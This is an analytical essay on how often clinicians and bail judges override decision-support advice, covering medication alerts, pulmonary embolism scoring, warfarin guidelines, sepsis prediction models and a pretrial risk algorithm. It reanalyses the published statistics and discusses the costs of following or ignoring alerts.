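Reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definite, meaning that only the drug could have caused them. Three of the four followed an alert that the drug exactly matched a recorded allergy, and involved reactions such as the flushing and rash that the antibiotic vancomycin can cause. The other 52 were "potential" events, which might have had another cause. For example, confusion may come from a sedative or from the illness that brought the patient to intensive care.

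Of the 56 adverse drug events, 36 were heart tracings that showed a corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, and doctors correct it for heart rate. The study counted any reading above that threshold as an event, whether or not the patient had symptoms. A long QT interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but most people with a long interval never develop one. The researchers acknowledged that other studies might not have counted these readings as events.

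Part of the difference between the two groups also comes from the choice of outcome. The pharmacists took the patient's initial QT interval into account when judging an override, so they were more likely to consider it inappropriate to give a rhythm-disturbing drug to someone whose interval was already long. Such a patient's interval was also more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds, with or without the drug. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure but not for the initial interval.

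In the one life-threatening event, a patient arrived with a corrected interval of 535 milliseconds, already over the limit. Staff overrode an alert and gave trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with the HIV drug ritonavir, and they were also giving the antipsychotic quetiapine. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The study could only classify the event as possibly related to the override.

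The headline rates of 16.5 and 2.74 are unweighted averages of the five rates in each of the table's last two columns, so 21 old-age overrides count as much as 1,806 drug-interaction overrides. Read as pooled rates, they would imply that only about 13 of the 56 events followed an inappropriate override. The rates for the separate types suggest that between 32 and 36 did, and that the other 20 to 24, roughly two in five, followed overrides the reviewers thought appropriate. By this estimate, events still followed inappropriate overrides far more often, at about 13 in 100 of those after which the patient received the drug, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 appropriate ones.

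The published confidence interval is also too narrow. The researchers gave a 95% interval of 4.63 to 7.71 for the odds ratio, but standard formulas for a sample with only 56 events give one at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4, and wider still if several events came from the same patient. The data therefore support the claim that events were several times as common after inappropriate overrides, but they don't establish that events were six times as common or that the overrides caused the whole difference.

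### Would obeying every alert have paid?

If we accept the reviewers' verdicts, the advice was right in 18.4% of the overridden cases in Boston, so *p* in the loss formula is 0.184. Obeying every alert would then have done better than the staff did only if *m*, the average loss from wrongly rejecting an alert, was more than about 4.4 times *f*, the loss from a needless change of order (0.816/0.184).

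For kidney alerts, meeting that condition would require *m* to be seven times *f*. For dose alerts, where reviewers disapproved of more than half of the overrides, obeying would be worthwhile even if *m* were slightly smaller than *f*. For old-age alerts, it would be worthwhile even if *m* were only a fifth of *f*. A hospital that told its staff to trust alerts in general would get the benefits of obeying dose and old-age alerts along with the harms of obeying kidney alerts.

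The figure of 4.4 compares how bad a needless change is with how bad a wrongly rejected alert is on average, and most wrongly rejected alerts do no harm. Counting injuries gives a more concrete comparison. Obeying every alert would have led to about 2,000 needless order changes and prevented at most the 56 events, which is at least 35 needless changes for every event prevented. Counting only the four definite events raises the figure to about 500.

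Whether preventing one event justifies 35 changes depends on what the changes involve. Swapping one painkiller for another is a minor change, but withholding potassium from a patient who lacks it can itself disturb the heart's rhythm. The two-year-old at Stanford's children's hospital needed the antibiotics that more than 100 alerts had warned against. Clinicians can also respond to many alerts with a middle course, such as a lower dose or closer monitoring, which a yes/no formula leaves out. For most of these alerts, a well-chosen middle course would probably have been better than either obeying or ignoring them.

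Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009), in *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, reached a similar view of alerts outside hospitals. From more than 270,000 prescriptions, they estimated that alerts had probably prevented over 400 adverse drug events, with more than 300 alerts for each event prevented. They recommended removing alerts of little clinical value.

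### Why other reviews give other answers

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers approved between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides. Approval rates also varied widely within single types of alert, from 0% to 95% for drug interactions and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney function. Only five of the studies looked for adverse drug events. All five found more of them after inappropriate overrides, but Poly and colleagues had too little data to give an overall rate.

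*Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) examined intensive care at the Boston hospital from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital still used software it had written itself. In that period, reviewers approved 27% of kidney overrides, against 87.5% after the hospital bought a commercial system. The hospital had tuned its old kidney alerts to be as specific as possible, and the commercial database added the potassium and magnesium warnings. The rise in approvals probably reflects these changes more than better judgment by doctors. The share of appropriate overrides therefore measures the quality of the alerts at least as much as that of the prescribers. The older study drew on more than 47,000 overrides and found seven adverse drug events in its sample, too few to give a reliable rate.

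The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend on which cases are reviewed, even within one hospital and period. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined high-dose alerts in the same hospital's intensive care units during 2016 and 2017. Reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, twice the share for dose alerts in the study of five alert types, though that study covered only 41 dose overrides, mostly for sedatives. Events followed 5.0 in 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 in 100 appropriate ones. With 88.8% of overrides appropriate, obeying every high-dose alert would be worthwhile only if *m* was at least about eight times *f*. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital,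 where reviewers judged 40% of overrides inappropriate. At that rate, the break-even ratio of *m* to *f* is 1.5.

*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports the most worrying result, from drug-interaction alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Prescribers overrode 95.7% of 16,011 alerts, including 87.3% of those in the most severe category. Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they examined appropriate, and only 0.5% of those in the most severe category. Taken at face value, these figures mean that obeying every alert would have been better, even if a needless change did slightly more harm than a missed warning.

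The 45.4% approval rate describes the reviewed sample, not the whole hospital. The published numbers fit a review of 564 overrides: all 193 in the most severe category and 371 of the 15,125 others. Reviewers approved 68.7% of those 371. The severe alerts lowered the average because they were about 1% of all overrides but a third of those reviewed. Weighting each group by its share of all overrides gives an approval rate of about 68%, and *m* would then have to be about twice *f* for obedience to be worthwhile.

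Patients received the drug after 423 of the 564 overrides. In these cases, events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, a twofold difference rather than a sixfold one. The 0.5% figure is still good reason for concern about the most severe alerts, though a rate so close to zero suggests that the criteria allowed almost no exceptions.

Chart reviews usually cover only overridden alerts, so they cannot detect alerts that doctors wrongly followed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) covered 200 overridden alerts and 182 that were not overridden. They came from a Korean hospital and involved 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often dismissed. Reviewers considered only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 that doctors did not override were irrelevant. Following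 an irrelevant alert may be harmless, but obeying alerts also has a downside, which most chart reviews leave out.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, many connected with the Boston hospital, whose criteria others then adopted. Results from elsewhere sometimes differ. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often disapproved of overrides of allergy alerts, which the Boston reviewers usually approved.

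### Does alert fatigue explain the high override rates?

The Saudi hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines that doctors ordered for inpatients. Across all patients, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. The usual explanation for such figures is alert fatigue, but clinicians who judged each alert would also override nearly all of them if nearly all were useless. A useless alert wastes a few seconds if clinicians are judging each one, but if they have stopped reading, it also makes them more likely to miss a good one.

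To tell the two apart, we can check whether clinicians treat serious alerts differently. Masud and colleagues analysed all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at the Alabama hospital saw in 2023, about 11 for each patient affected. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts where the recorded reaction was not life-threatening and 98.5% where it was. If they had weighed each warning, we might expect a larger difference. Doctors there also told the researchers informally that they could predict when a false alert would appear, and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, prescribers overrode severe interaction alerts only slightly less often than other interaction alerts.

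Staff in Boston dismissed more than nine in ten warnings about doses, interactions and kidneys but accepted almost every warning about old age, so they cannot have been dismissing everything unread. The researchers suggested that the old-age alerts fitted the individual patient best.

Alerts at the Boston hospital increased about fivefold when it changed systems in 2015, and override rates rose for some types of alert. Alert fatigue would produce that pattern, but the new system also dropped the hospital's own refinements and moved alerts to signing, when the prescriber had settled on the drug. A review of charts from one period can't separate these causes because it doesn't follow the same clinicians as their alerts become more or less frequent.

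Masud and colleagues propose removing alerts for drugs that the patient has already taken safely. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the hospital had given the patient the same drug before, and in 52% it had done so after recording the allergy. Only 9.7% of alerts were for the exact drug on the allergy list. The researchers estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts.

But an earlier dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. Staff may have given it after dismissing an alert out of habit, and the researchers did not check the charts for reactions. They accept that habit could explain part of the pattern and that nobody yet knows how many alerts a hospital can safely remove. If it can remove many, clinicians would have fewer useless alerts to dismiss without having to trust the software more.

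### A national price for inappropriate overrides

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events resulting from inappropriate medication-related alert*, estimated what wrongly overridden alerts cost American hospitals. They started with a random sample of 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, for whom doctors had placed 1,639,294 medication orders. Regression models scaled these orders up to the 29.7 million adult discharges from American hospitals in 2014, using a national sample of hospital stays. The researchers then took rates for the later steps from earlier medical studies. Dividing each result by the one before it gives the rates that their basic model implies:

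| Step | Estimate | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult discharges, 2014 | 29.7 million | |
| Medication orders | 1.07 billion | 36 per discharge |
| Alerts | 78.8 million | 7.4 per 100 orders |
| Alerts inappropriately overridden | 5.5 million | 7 per 100 alerts |
| Adverse drug events | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 such overrides |
| Cost of treating them | $871 million to $1.8 billion | $4,430 to $9,160 per event |

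The total is $29 to $61 per discharge. Each step multiplies the one before, so an error in any rate changes the final cost by the same percentage. The choice of regression model has little effect, since the alternatives lowered the number of alerts by at most 5%. The published range comes entirely from the two prices used for an event and does not reflect uncertainty in the share of alerts wrongly overridden or in the number of events that follow.

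Both of those inputs vary far more between studies than the price does. In the six intensive care units, staff inappropriately overrode about 16 of every 100 studied or comparable alerts, rather than 7, if the reviewers' verdicts held for all the alerts. Edrees and colleagues found 9.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides that led to a dose, rather than 3.6. Using both figures raises the estimated cost about sixfold, to between $5 billion and $11 billion. Neither figure suits an ordinary ward, where patients are less ill and alerts less selected. But if only one event in 14 was definitely due to the drug, as in the six units, hospitals could attribute only $62 million to $129 million of the original estimate to overrides with certainty.

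The number of alerts is just as uncertain. The Korean hospital's software produced 10.5 alerts per 100 orders and the Saudi hospitals' produced 323 per 100 for inpatients, so the 7.4 that Slight and colleagues used may not apply to hospitals with other systems. The estimate would also be too high if its event rate includes injuries that would have happened anyway. Edrees and colleagues found that events were nearly half as common after appropriate overrides as after inappropriate ones.

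Slight and colleagues considered their range cautious because it leaves out lawsuits and the cost of the injuries to patients. It also leaves out most of the cost of obeying alerts. They priced the *npm* term of the loss formula, the harm from wrongly rejected advice, but not *n*(1 − *p*)*f*, the harm that appropriate overrides avoided. They did count the time that doctors and pharmacists spend responding to alerts, at 175,000 hours and $16.9 million a year, or eight seconds per alert. If clinicians took a minute to consider each one, the same 78.8 million alerts would take 1.3 million hours and cost about $127 million, not counting the effects of any changed orders.

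## Hospital records of risk scores and warnings that clinicians did not act on

Chart reviewers judge whether an override was right by reading the doctor's notes. Other researchers compare recorded outcomes, such as scan results or whether the patient left hospital alive, between patients whose doctors followed the advice and those whose doctors did not. This method can cover thousands of patients and does not depend on a reviewer's criteria. But doctors chose which advice to act on, so the two groups of patients differed from the start.

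### Scans for a clot in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. It can kill within hours, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, also occur in many milder illnesses. Doctors look for it with a CT scan after injecting a contrast dye. The scan is fast and accurate, so they order it freely, and most scans find no clot. According to *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, the dye carries a 14% risk of kidney injury and the radiation a lifetime cancer risk of up to 2.76%.

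The Wells score helps doctors decide whom to scan for a lung clot. Signs of a clot in the leg count for 3 points, and so does the doctor's opinion that a lung clot is at least as likely as any other explanation. A fast pulse, recent surgery or bed rest, and an earlier clot count for 1.5 points each. Coughing up blood and cancer count for 1 each. The score therefore already includes the doctor's judgment, which weakens the argument that doctors override it because they sense something it leaves out.

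In the two-band version, a patient with more than 4 points goes straight to the scanner. A patient with 4 or fewer first has a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment released when the body breaks down a clot. A normal level makes a clot very unlikely, so the doctor can skip the scan. A raised level doesn't confirm a clot, because surgery, infection, pregnancy and old age also raise it, so the patient goes on to the scan. *Effectiveness of Clinical Decision Tools in Predicting Pulmonary Embolism* also describes a three-band version, in which everyone below 7 points has the blood test first. A doctor who sends a patient with 5 points straight to the scanner therefore follows the two-band version but overrides the three-band one.

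Yan and colleagues (2017), in the journal *Radiology*, studied an American emergency department whose ordering software used the two-band version. Between January 2011 and August 2013, doctors ordered 2,993 scans, 589 of them (20%) against the advice. They found clots on 25 of those 589 scans (4.2%), compared with 270 of the 2,404 scans that followed the advice (11.2%).

Part of that gap is expected, because the 589 patients had scores that indicated a clot was unlikely. Their scans would have found fewer clots even if every doctor had a good reason for ordering one. The odds of finding a clot were 65% lower after an override in the raw figures, and 51% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk factors.

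Not all 564 clot-free scans in the override group were needless. In 563 of the 589 cases the doctor had skipped the D-dimer test, and nobody knows how many of those tests would have been raised and led to the same scan. If half had been raised, following the advice would have spared about 280 patients a scan, roughly 9% of all the scans the department ordered. The 25 clots are not evidence in favour of the overrides, because most of those patients would probably have had a raised D-dimer and been scanned anyway. Following the advice required only a blood test, so skipping it did net harm even if only a modest share of the tests would have been normal.

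In the other 26 cases, doctors scanned patients who had a low score and a normal D-dimer, and found no clot. NEJM Clinician's summary of *Effectiveness and acceptability of a computerized decision support system* (2011), a study at a community hospital, reports 15 more such scans, and *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA* reports seven, all without a clot. With only 48 scans in total, the true rate of clots could still be as high as 6%. In *Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans*, 2.9% of patients with a normal D-dimer had a significant clot. The researchers suggested several reasons, including different D-dimer tests, patients with old clots or already on blood thinners, and disagreement among radiologists. Some of those patients may also have had high Wells scores, in which case the rule would have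 recommended a scan.

Studies of scanned patients miss the more dangerous kind of override, in which the doctor decides against a scan that the score recommends. The community hospital study did include 44 people with a high probability of a clot whose doctors did not scan them. But if one in 20 such people had a clot, the group would contain only about two, so the study was far too small to give a reliable rate of missed clots.

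Doctors who overrode advice on when to scan for lung clots did better in some hospitals than in others. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, a study of 1,566 patients at a teaching hospital, reports that scans found a clot in 19% of cases when doctors had followed the Wells score and in 11% when they had bypassed it. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* describes a narrower gap among inpatients, in a study led by Amita Sharma of Massachusetts General Hospital. There, 18.3% of scans that followed the advice found a clot, compared with 14.2% of scans that went against it. Since about one in seven scans ordered against the advice still found a clot, many of the doctors who ordered them had good reason.

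It is better to compare whole departments before and after they introduce the advice, because doctors then don't choose which patients are in each group. *The Impact of Clinical Decision Rules on Computed Tomography Use and Yield* (2016) pooled such studies and found that the share of scans showing a clot rose from 9% to 12%. Only two of the studies reported enough data to compare missed clots, and they found no difference. Among the 1,363 emergency patients in *Computerised clinical decision support for suspected PE* (2015), the share scanned fell from 55% to 49%, and use of the tool was associated with fewer symptomatic clots. So a department can cut scanning by about a tenth without obvious harm, although other practices may have changed over the same period.

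The fall in scanning does not show that the avoided scans were useless. In Sharma's study, scans per admission fell by 7.4%, but the overall share that found a clot did not change. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces volume of CT pulmonary angiogram requests* describes the same pattern across 12 hospitals, where scanning fell by nearly 15%. A truly unchanged share would mean that doctors avoided useful and useless scans at the same rate. However, Sharma's 5,372 scans were too few to reliably detect the rise of one to one and a half percentage points expected if all the avoided scans had been clot-free.

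### Blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat

A scan shows at once whether a patient had a clot, but hospital records can't show which patients a drug saved from a future stroke. Doctors prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. The drug cuts the risk of stroke by 68% on average but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding.

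The CHADS2 score estimates a patient's stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. In 2006 the American College of Cardiology began to recommend basing treatment on it. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, asked why so many doctors still did not follow this recommendation. They used the records of about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients treated by nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013.

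To separate doctors who did not know the guideline from those who knew it and departed from it, the researchers searched clinical notes for each doctor's first mention of the score. Before that date, doctors treated about half their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterwards, prescriptions to low-risk patients fell by 4.9 percentage points and those to high-risk patients rose by 1.6 points. Doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. A doctor who mentioned the score in one patient's notes may not have worked it out for the next patient, so some of these departures may not be overrides in the strict sense.

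The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on patient-level data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin lowered stroke risk for different kinds of people. The reduction was about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and about 3 for those near the bottom. They applied these estimates to the veterans to simulate three policies, which they compared with what doctors actually did. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes half the patients receive the drug and that it prevents 4.1 strokes for every 100 people treated.

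| Policy | More strokes prevented per bleed caused | Extra strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Every doctor knows the score | 1% | about 2 |
| Doctors treat the same number of patients, highest scores first | 14% | about 29 |
| The same, with a better score built from the trial estimates | 22% | about 45 |

Abaluck and colleagues put the largest gain at 24% in the 2020 version of the paper. On either figure, almost all of the gain came from following a guideline rather than from hearing about it. In both versions, the doctors' choices were about as good as choosing patients at random.

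This conclusion depends on doctors having no good reason to depart from the score. The researchers tested this by adding facts missing from the trials, such as patients' risk of falls and whether they took their medicines reliably, and these explained very little of what doctors did. But the researchers assumed that warfarin caused about the same number of extra bleeds in every patient, because the trials gave no clear evidence of a difference.

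A hypothetical example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose warfarin prevents 6 strokes per 100 patients in one group and 3 per 100 in another. If it causes 2 bleeds per 100 in both groups, it prevents 3 strokes per bleed in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so the first should have priority. Now suppose the patients most prone to strokes are also most prone to bleeding, and the drug causes 3 bleeds per 100 in the first group and 1 per 100 in the second. It then prevents 2 strokes per bleed in the first group and 3 in the second, so the second should have priority, but a score that counts only stroke risk would still rank the first group higher.

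Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) rewrote the paper around this problem as *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* They found that veterans with more to gain from warfarin were also at higher risk of bleeding. The trials had enrolled healthier people, whose bleeding risk without the drug was 2.7%, compared with 5.0% among the veterans. The researchers therefore evaluated the doctors under two assumptions that they could not distinguish using the trial data. If extra bleeds from warfarin were unrelated to its benefit, none of the simulated doctors did better than strict use of CHADS2. If extra bleeds rose in proportion to a patient's underlying bleeding risk, more than 90% did better. More than 90% also did better when the researchers judged each strategy by its worse result under the two assumptions.

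According to Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, following known guidelines may do worse than treating patients at random. Ranking patients by how likely doctors in general are to treat them does better than strict adherence. Doctors seem to have weighed bleeding risk, which CHADS2 leaves out, so the departures from guidelines that seemed to cause avoidable strokes in the first paper may have been reasonable. The drug's effect on bleeding in these patients is unknown, and so is whether the departures helped or harmed patients overall. The estimate that stricter adherence would prevent 22% more strokes still holds if the extra bleeds were spread evenly across patients, but it no longer supports a general call for stricter adherence.

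### A sepsis alert and the teams that answered late

Sepsis is the body's extreme response to an infection, and delaying antibiotics can be fatal. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which scans hospital records for signs of sepsis. When the system raises an alert, a clinician opens a page and records whether the patient seems to have sepsis.

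Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom TREWS raised an alert before anyone gave antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent one death for every 30 patients whose alerts would otherwise be confirmed late or never.

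The two groups differed in how ill they were, so the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how severe their illness was when the alert fired. That adjustment can't remove differences between the care teams. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients with late confirmations may have had smaller or overwhelmed teams, and that the researchers call their result an association for this reason. A team with too few nurses would confirm alerts late and also give antibiotics, fluids and other care late, with or without the software.

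Differences in how busy teams were could plausibly account for part of the effect. Suppose half the patients have busy teams and half have calm ones, and that confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Calm teams confirm 60% of alerts promptly and 14% of their patients die, while busy teams confirm 40% promptly and 20% of their patients die. Then 16.4% of patients with prompt confirmation die, against 17.6% of the others, a gap of 1.2 points even though confirmation does nothing. To produce the full 3.3-point gap this way, the death rate would have to be 16.5 points higher for busy teams than for calm ones, which seems too much. Other unrecorded differences could account for more of the effect. Adams and colleagues had no source of near-random variation like the emergency shifts in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack study.

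Even without that problem, the study would not measure what is lost by overriding. Clinicians who had not confirmed an alert after three hours might have read it and disagreed, or might not have opened it. Clinicians across the hospitals evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours, with similar rates for patients who had sepsis, and confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for those patients. Multiplying the two rates suggests that, at three hours, clinicians had confirmed about 52% of the alerts on sepsis patients, had evaluated another 21% without confirming them, and had not yet evaluated 27%. If so, more than half of the unconfirmed alerts had not been evaluated. Raising clinicians' trust in the system might persuade those who had read an alert and doubted it, but a team that has not had time to look needs more staff or a better way of delivering the alert.

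### A sepsis model that was weaker than advertised

The TREWS result is worth acting on only if the alerts are good, and hospitals often install alerts without checking. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to much of the American hospital industry, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. (Adrian Wong, who led the Boston studies of drug alerts, is a different person.)

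The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

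The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it used billing codes to identify sepsis, which mean little to a doctor treating a patient. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An alert based on such an order could reach a doctor who already suspected an infection, and would then look accurate without adding new information.

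The Michigan figures can be used to estimate the harm if staff had ignored every alert. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Doctors gave 660 of the 843 timely antibiotics anyway, so the alert could have led to earlier treatment for the other 183, or one in 38 alerts. If prompt attention lowered their risk of death by the 3.3 percentage points found for TREWS, about six more patients would have died in ten and a half months if staff had ignored all the alerts, or one for roughly every 1,150 alerts. That is far fewer than people would expect from a count of 2,552 sepsis cases or a claim that the model detects sepsis early.

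Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version. The new model's alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, depending on the health system. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

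These results probably overstate the accuracy of the alerts that staff would see. The AUC treats each hospital stay as a single prediction, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) calculated the AUC both per stay and per prediction for 31,951 stays in three Massachusetts hospitals, where the untuned model ran without clinicians seeing its output. The AUC was 0.86 per stay, but 0.62 per prediction when the target was sepsis in the next eight hours.

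Most of the difference comes from which scores are used when counting by stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, the analyst takes the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so false alarms from earlier in the stay are not counted. For a patient who did not, the analyst takes the highest score of the entire stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for the others, which left little time for a false alarm. Nurses see each prediction as it arrives, and when the researchers counted individual predictions, they found 24 false alerts for each true one.

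With 24 false alerts for each true one, *p* in the loss formula is 0.04, so responding to every alert is worthwhile only if ignoring a true alert does more than 24 times the harm of responding to a false one. That could easily be the case when the response is a quick look at the patient, since untreated sepsis kills, but it may not be when the response is a course of antibiotics, which carries its own risks. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which many hospitals do to limit alert fatigue, cut the AUC to 0.53 in the same study. Under this practice, an early false alarm can silence a later alert that comes closer to the onset of sepsis and that staff should act on.

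The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths, and a silent model cannot affect them. The most direct evidence on outcomes comes from a trial of the older version, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2021), in which a Cleveland emergency department randomised 598 patients to standard care or to care in which the model's warnings appeared in the record and also went to a pharmacist. The hospital silenced the warnings for the standard-care group but still logged them, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Patients whose clinicians saw the warnings received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. Total use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ, so the warnings don't seem to have led to over-treatment.

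A gain of 40 minutes seems small for an extra day and a half out of hospital, and with fewer than 600 patients at one site, chance may have inflated the second figure. The benefit also can't be credited to the warning alone, because a pharmacist was involved. Even so, the trial suggests that hospitals can benefit from a model with a poor AUC if someone has the job of acting on its alerts, and that this hospital lost some benefit by silencing the model altogether.

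## Natural experiments with bail judges and hiring managers

A natural experiment avoids much of the confounding that remains in hospital records after adjustment, because cases are assigned to decision-makers for reasons unrelated to their details. If a court gives each defendant to whichever judge is on duty, every judge receives a similar mix of people over thousands of cases. If more of one judge's defendants then miss court dates, the judge's decisions are probably the reason. This comparison measures the combined effect of a judge's overrides, so it can't show whether any single override was right.

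Angelova and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues before them, relied on the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges, but they studied a court where the judges saw the algorithm's advice.

### A court where judges see the score

The court serves a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States and sits day and night, with judges taking turns. The researchers analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Within the same kind of shift, different judges saw defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

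Before each hearing, the judge receives a file with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Each score adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. The algorithm recommends detention for the about 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. The recommendations still influenced them, because the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detention.

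### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did. That is a difference in values. A judge may also override it because they disagree about which defendants are the risky ones, and only this disagreement tests their skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

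**Effect of a judge's overrides = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎**

Here *M*ⱼ is the share of the people released by judge *j* who commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends. *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive result means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. A judge who releases more people but ranks them as the algorithm does gets a result of zero.

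The researchers can count *M*ⱼ directly, but not *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. The random assignment of judges offers a way around this selective outcomes problem.

Suppose each judge receives 1,000 similar defendants, and the algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest risk scores. Judge A releases 80% of those 800, and 11% of the people released commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90% of a matching group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. For Judge C, the figures are 95% and 12.5%. The misconduct rate rises one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so a straight line through the three judges' results reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%. The algorithm would have released all 800, including the people the judges detained. An estimated 13% of them, or about 104, would have committed misconduct.

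Suppose Judge D also releases 800 of their 1,000 defendants, though not the same 800, and 124 of them commit misconduct. That rate is 15.5%, compared with 13% for the algorithm, so Judge D's overrides added 2.5 percentage points. Judge E releases 800 and 92 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 11.5%, which is 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. For a judge who releases 900, the researchers change the algorithm's cutoff so that it releases the 900 defendants with the lowest scores.

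Without random assignment, the data would barely narrow down the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. That share could be anywhere from zero, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, to 98%, if none would have.

### What the overrides cost

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, with a standard error of 0.5. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at their own release rate and 10% did better. They also estimated that 69% did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. Their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' override decisions as no better than random.

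The 90% figure is an estimate with a standard error of 6 points. Some judges heard little more than 100 cases, so luck could easily have made a judge look better or worse than the algorithm. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve, and the correction raised the share well above the raw count. The data are too noisy to identify with confidence which judges belong to the other 10%.

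The researchers estimate that if the algorithm had made every decision at the judges' existing release rates, the city would have had about 300 fewer offences a year, a reduction they value at $2.8 million.

The raw numbers make it possible to check how much of this depends on the extrapolation:

| | Defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released, as advised | 28,208 | 14% |
| Released against advice | 3,142 | 29% |
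| Detained against advice | 3,784 | Not observed |
| Detained, as advised | 2,721 | Not observed |

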